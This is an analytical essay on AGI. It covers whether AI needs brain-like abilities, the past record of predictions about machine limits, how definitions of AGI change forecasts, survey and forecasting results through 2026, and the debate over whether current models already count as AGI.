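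In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and 25 colleagues, including LeCun, argue that faster progress in AI requires investment in fundamental research in "NeuroAI", the overlap between neuroscience and AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one at dealing with its surroundings. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The test shifts the focus from language and games to abilities that animals evolved long before people existed.

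The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* quotes a reply to the common remark that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The reply is that aircraft engineers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, while AI researchers are trying to reach human-level intelligence. But this doesn't distinguish human-level from human-like intelligence. An engineer should probably study birds closely to build an aircraft that can land on a branch, but has less reason to when building one to carry passengers across an ocean.

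An artificial beaver would be good evidence of progress towards robots that can work in messy places, but a system may not have to pass such a test before it can do a lawyer's job. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) found that children with spinal muscular atrophy, which can prevent them from ever walking, had normal intelligence. This suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on much practice at moving around. It doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body, because these children still see, touch and deal with other people.

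### Innate drives

A learner also needs a signal of what is worth learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies rewards, reflexes and signals about what to pay attention to.

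Suppose a baby's brainstem has a crude detector that produces fear when something small scuttles nearby. The detector can't process words, but the cortex learns to predict when the detector will fire, so eventually the child jumps on hearing "there's a spider on your back". The innate fear signal has become attached to an idea that evolution never had to specify.

The best-understood signal of this kind involves dopamine. It appears to follow an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which in a simplified form calculates:

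surprise = reward now + value expected from here on − value expected a moment ago

In a simple example, a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. The surprise at each step is the reward received, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces a surprise of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With practice, the monkey comes to expect the juice when it sees the light. The light then produces a surprise of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the surprise is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto had described the algorithm in the 1980s, years before anyone connected it with dopamine.

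Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the NeuroAI paper, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do. In 2016, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that different brain areas learn from different objectives, which change as a person develops. This would fit with the genome's small size, because a short rule for giving rewards can shape a lifetime of learning.

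Language models have objectives too, but fairly simple ones. They learn to predict text, then to produce answers that people prefer, and then to solve problems that software can check. AlphaGo Zero became better than any person at Go with a reward only for winning, so simple objectives can be enough. A lack of curiosity would more plausibly hold machines back than a lack of hunger or embarrassment. In video games where rewards are rare, programs that got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations have done much better than programs without one. This suggests that some drives improve performance and that engineers can add them without copying the hypothalamus. Byrnes himself thinks people's social drives matter mostly for whether an AI would care about us, and that AGI could exist without them.

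### Where missing abilities might come from

Even if AGI needs one of these abilities, the idea for how to build it may not have to come from neuroscience. Renato Duarte's citation analysis in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) shows that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that recent advances in AI owe surprisingly little to neuroscience in how they work, though he considers the human brain more efficient and flexible than any machine.

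Zador calls transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" in Middlebrooks's *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024). David Sussillo, another co-author of the NeuroAI paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. His interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) covers how neuroscience and AI have diverged and where they might still meet. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that studying the brain may still help AI in the long term.

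Sam Gershman, whom Murray quotes in *The promise of NeuroAI*, expects engineering problems to constrain algorithms more than biology does. Temporal difference learning supports this view, since the algorithm existed before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain. One example can't show that the next useful idea will come the same way, but forecasters shouldn't assume that AI has to wait for neuroscience.

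### The record of such claims

People have often claimed that machines would need a particular human ability, and some of these claims were badly wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play. Deep Blue later beat Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess.

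Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, said in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most AI researchers once thought a network with random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated without a lot of innate structure. "And they were wrong," he said. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly claimed that children can't learn syntax from examples without innate constraints. Language models seem to have no constraints specific to language, so they are evidence against the idea that nothing could learn syntax without them. Neither these models nor the BabyLM results settle whether a child could do so from the few words children hear.

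In January 2022, LeCun made the unusually clear prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He thought no text explained this. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. He was wrong that text wasn't enough to get the answer, though he may still be right that people learn this fact differently.

Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a program had needed over 900 hours of play to learn the video game Frostbite, while people needed about two. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, although it still did badly at Frostbite.

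Other claims have lasted longer. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at seeing and moving, and we still don't have general-purpose household robots. Catastrophic forgetting remains a problem more than 35 years after McCloskey and Cohen described it. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes an image classifier that correctly identifies a chihuahua, then labels it a microwave with high confidence after someone adds noise that people can't see. The article says more data and computing power have not solved this problem.

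In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that explicit rules couldn't capture skills that people can't put into words, and he was right about the methods of his time. Researchers in the 1970s questioned doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of rules for diagnosing infections, but the rules left out anything the doctors couldn't express. Neural networks later avoided this problem by learning from examples.

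This list is too small to give a success rate, and it is selective because people like to retell embarrassing predictions. But critics who described a weakness in existing methods have generally done better than those who inferred from it that machines would never do a particular task.

### How a missing ability would change the date

A missing ability affects when AGI arrives only if AGI needs it, and the effect then depends on how soon someone develops it. As an invented example, suppose everything else AGI needs will be ready by 2030, and each missing ability has a 10% chance of being solved each year from 2026. The forecast then depends heavily on how many of the missing abilities we assume AGI needs.

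| Assumption | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No missing ability is needed | 100% | 100% |
| There is a 40% chance that one is needed | 74% | 85% |
| One is certainly needed | 34% | 61% |
| Four are needed, each with its own discovery | 1% | 14% |
| Four are needed, but one discovery supplies them all | 34% | 61% |

In the first row, AI bypasses the human way of learning. Transformer, for instance, concedes that language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready. LeCun's position fits the third or fifth row, because he thinks human-level AI requires more than scaling but believes he knows roughly what is missing.

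Bakshi's argument in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is closer to the fourth row. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that no single advance in design can satisfy them all because no constraint reduces to another. This doesn't follow, because one change to a system can meet several requirements even if we need different sciences to describe them, just as one training method has improved language models at both law and mathematics.

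Byrnes expects something like the last row, but more sudden. He doubts that language models will reach AGI, and thinks that once somebody finds a learning algorithm like the brain's, getting from there to superintelligence may take very little further research. On this view, a long period without AGI would be poor evidence that it was still far away. Computers may already be fast enough to run such an algorithm, and performance trends in today's systems would give little warning because those systems work differently.

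## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast

Whether AGI needs a body or the ability to keep learning depends partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions vary widely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that AGI already exists. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there", taking AGI to mean AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Their answers could differ this much even if both men expected much the same from AI over the next few years.

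### What the definitions require

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five families by the achievement they require, such as completing tasks, replacing workers or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position rejects setting a threshold. For forecasters, it is more useful to group definitions by what someone would have to observe to know that AGI had arrived, which gives four groups.

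| AGI requires | Example | What would settle that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tests | A full score on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues | One system passes every test in a set that somebody fixed beforehand |
| Performance of paid work | OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | AI systems do whole jobs as well as experienced workers in trials across most of the economy |
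| Human-like processes | The view that a system must produce its answers in roughly the way people do | Experiments inside the system show that it relies on the same steps as people |
| Brain-like mechanisms | A working simulation of a human brain | The system's parts and activity match a brain's closely enough, and it behaves like a person |

Test-based definitions make it easiest to judge whether AGI has arrived, but a system that passes the tests may not have the consequences people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and doesn't directly predict automation.

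Definitions based on paid work are closer to what most people want to know, but much harder to check. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI does more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government database of occupations. It draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

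That forecast is for "minimally sufficient quality", and a job is more than a list of separate tasks. Suppose a project has ten tasks, an AI succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes. If the failures are independent, the project succeeds only about 60% of the time. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether AGI must do most tasks or most jobs.

The other two groups rarely appear in forecasts. Researchers have no agreed list of the processes a human-like system would need, so nobody could say when one had arrived. Hardly anyone requires brain-like mechanisms either, although in 1997 Mark Gubrud, apparently the first to use the term AGI, described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Forecasters who start from the brain usually define AGI in other ways. Cotra, for instance, used biological anchors to forecast the arrival of an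 AI that she defined by its effect on the economy.

### Current forecasts

The table gives recent dates from four organisations. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates are from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish papers on AI. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the latest survey results.

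| Forecast | When people made it | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a text-only Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school maths exam, and learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
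| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, **conditional** on its happening before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, **conditional** on its happening before 2100 |
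| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | December 2024 | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

The AI Futures dates aren't for AGI under most definitions, since an AI could do all of a company's coding and still be unable to manage its staff. Conditions that look more demanding also don't always have later dates. Metaculus's second question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work. Yet the Metaculus date is 18 years earlier than the experts'. The institute's condition is harder in a different way, because a single office job that AI couldn't do well enough would delay AGI.

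The conditional medians are easy to misread. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the middle date if it does. That implies a chance of only about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not must be later. (This is approximate, because it combines medians of two separate answers.)

The question is also about what the panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. The institute confused the two on an earlier question, when it reported a 23% probability of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030 but had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress in 2030, because they expect experts to disagree, without thinking the scenario has a 23% chance of happening. The institute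 reworded the result after criticism, as an update to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains.

### Two questions in one survey

We can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the definitions, because different people answered at different times. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is much better evidence. Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and randomly gave them one of two questions. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Because the researchers were assigned at random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed much.

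The group considering tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the group considering occupations gave the same chance by 2116. Their dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037 respectively.

This result is strange because the second date should be no later than the first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all the tasks that make up each occupation. So a stricter definition doesn't explain the 69-year gap. Much of it may be a framing effect, where people answer differently when the same thing is presented in another way.

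The researchers say they don't know what caused the difference. They point out that the occupations group had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think that an occupation involves more than its tasks.

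Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The survey gave half of the respondents certain years and asked for the probability that something would happen by each. It gave the other half certain probabilities and asked for the years. People tend to give later dates when they are given the years. For example, somebody might say there is a 40% chance by 2045, but name 2040 when asked for the year with a 50% chance. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting just one median. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and summarises them as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

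AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier and the gap has narrowed, but the choice of question still changes the forecast more than two years of progress in AI did. The latest answers are nearly two years old. Portfolio reports that about 10% of invited researchers responded, and that AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish fewer papers than they used to.

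### Who answers, and when

Experts' and superforecasters' answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's question differed by only three years, but the choice of respondents can matter a lot. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. That 44-year gap is not far short of the 56-year gap between the two questions in the latest survey.

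Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The sample is small, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from what company researchers see at work and how much from the sort of person who joins an AI company.

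Opinions can also change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin writes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031, over a decade before AI Impacts' earlier date. But Cybernews asked different people, nearly two years later, and used a definition that was easier to meet. A system had to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained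 person, including tasks it hadn't been trained for, but it didn't have to do every task or work more cheaply than a person. We can't tell how much each of these three differences contributed to the earlier forecast.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus judged the same systems and reached the opposite conclusion in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their published reply.

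Chen and colleagues' argument, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe it, is roughly this:

1. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, with both breadth and depth.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond any person's.
3. We infer it in people from what they say and do, and should treat machines the same way.
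4. Language models hold good conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. They haven't made revolutionary discoveries, but neither have most people.
5. So language models have general intelligence, if individual people do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues start from a different definition:

1. AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and behaviour directed by the system's own goals.
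2. Benchmark scores don't establish this, because developers train systems for the tests, and the same answer can come from very different processes.
3. Current models lack persistent goals, do badly when conditions change slightly, and depend on people to set up and check their work.
4. So they aren't AGI.

| Point at issue | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | What they disagree about |
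|---|---|---|---|
| Does AGI need its own goals? | No, an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent | Yes | The word |
| Does the process matter? | Only behaviour is needed as evidence | Yes, because similar behaviour can hide different abilities | Mostly the word |
| Do mistakes count against it? | People have false memories and biases too | Yes, if the system fails in systematic ways | Both |
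| Do models cope with unfamiliar problems? | Well enough | Often not | The facts |

The two sides hardly disagree about the facts when it comes to goals. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals, but they don't think AGI requires them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of weakening the original definition of AGI, but the history doesn't clearly support them. Gubrud's definition also required systems to be usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence, so economic definitions are not new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only the rewards an agent gets. By that standard, an unusual process doesn't in itself count against a system, though it may be a reason to expect failures in untested environments.

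Their best evidence is of this second kind. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, the two often gave the same final rating. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This is a difference in performance as well as process, and it would matter in many jobs.

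Some of their other evidence is old. To show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, they cite studies from 2023, when models were much weaker than those in the later part of Mertens and colleagues' data. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after both articles, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. But Wiblin reports that AI still struggles with messy real-world work such as running a shop. He also mentions a rule of thumb at METR that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Retrying therefore helps with only some of its failures.

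Published replies have mostly attacked the inference from behaviour. In *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026), Alfredo Vannacci argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. He says we don't fully understand what produces human thought, but we know that language models work by predicting words, which he thinks explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. This argument seems to prove too much, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained everything they do in terms of neurons. And, as with Riley's argument, knowing that a model predicts words doesn't tell us how it predicts them.

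The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a stronger version in the comments on Daily Nous. He says that a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making convincing fakes. In the same way, behaviour that is good evidence of intelligence in a person may be weaker evidence in a machine that engineers trained on human writing. This is a fair point, and a reason to test models on problems they can't have copied. But Maudlin is using "intelligence" to mean cognition when he says, like Block, that no performance alone could convince him, because a lookup table could produce it.

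Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, thinks Chen and colleagues changed definitions partway through. They define AGI by the tasks people can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" when critics mention tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) says the bigger problem is the question itself, because human-level intelligence covers many intertwined abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

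The history of the dispute suggests the same thing. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, and Marcus (2023) rejected its claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. AI systems improved enormously over the next two and a half years, but neither side changed its verdict.

### Would declaring a definition help?

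Aguilera Briones proposes that nobody can judge a public claim about AGI until its supporters specify four things: the definition, which people the AI has to match, which tasks count, and who decides whether it has succeeded. The definition "better than a human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least which people and which tasks.

Aguilera Briones applies the different definitions to the typical claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. A loose performance definition can support the claim, but the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't, because it requires the AI to match the adult in every domain. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" puts the same systems at its lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI". Definitions based on paid work give no clear answer without evidence that AI can replace workers.

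The demonstration is helpful, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and wrote the claim, and acknowledges that nobody else has tried the method. The verdicts also rely on sources from 2024 and 2025, including the best score from the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which the 2026 winner far surpassed. A declaration should therefore also give the date of its evidence. Forecasters would need to add whether their forecast date is conditional, and whether they mean that AI could do the work or that it is already doing it.

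Precise definitions also have drawbacks. Metaculus's questions are precise enough to settle, but a system could pass the first one and still be useless in most jobs. Developers can also train systems for any test announced in advance. If forecasters then replace it with a harder test, they may be correcting a real mistake, but they will look like they are changing the standard to avoid admitting that a system met it. Aguilera Briones suggests that revisions should apply only to future results, which would at least stop people from rejecting a test after seeing which systems passed it.

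If Chen's team and Marcus's both stated their definitions, much of their dispute would disappear. Chen's team would claim that language models can answer questions across many fields about as well as individual people can, while Marcus's would claim that no AI yet pursues its own goals reliably in unfamiliar situations. Both claims could be true. The teams would still disagree about how well models cope with new problems, but they could test that with an experiment.

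Forecasters would still disagree a lot about dates if they shared a definition of AGI. Everyone who answered the question about tasks in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was given the same definition, but their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would meet it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Some of that spread is each person's own uncertainty, and some is disagreement about how fast AI will improve and whether AGI needs abilities that current methods can't provide.

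People would also still disagree about which definition should count when money or regulation depends on it, and more evidence about AI can't settle that. This problem arose in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI was reached. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI initially had the right to decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depend on any technological milestone.
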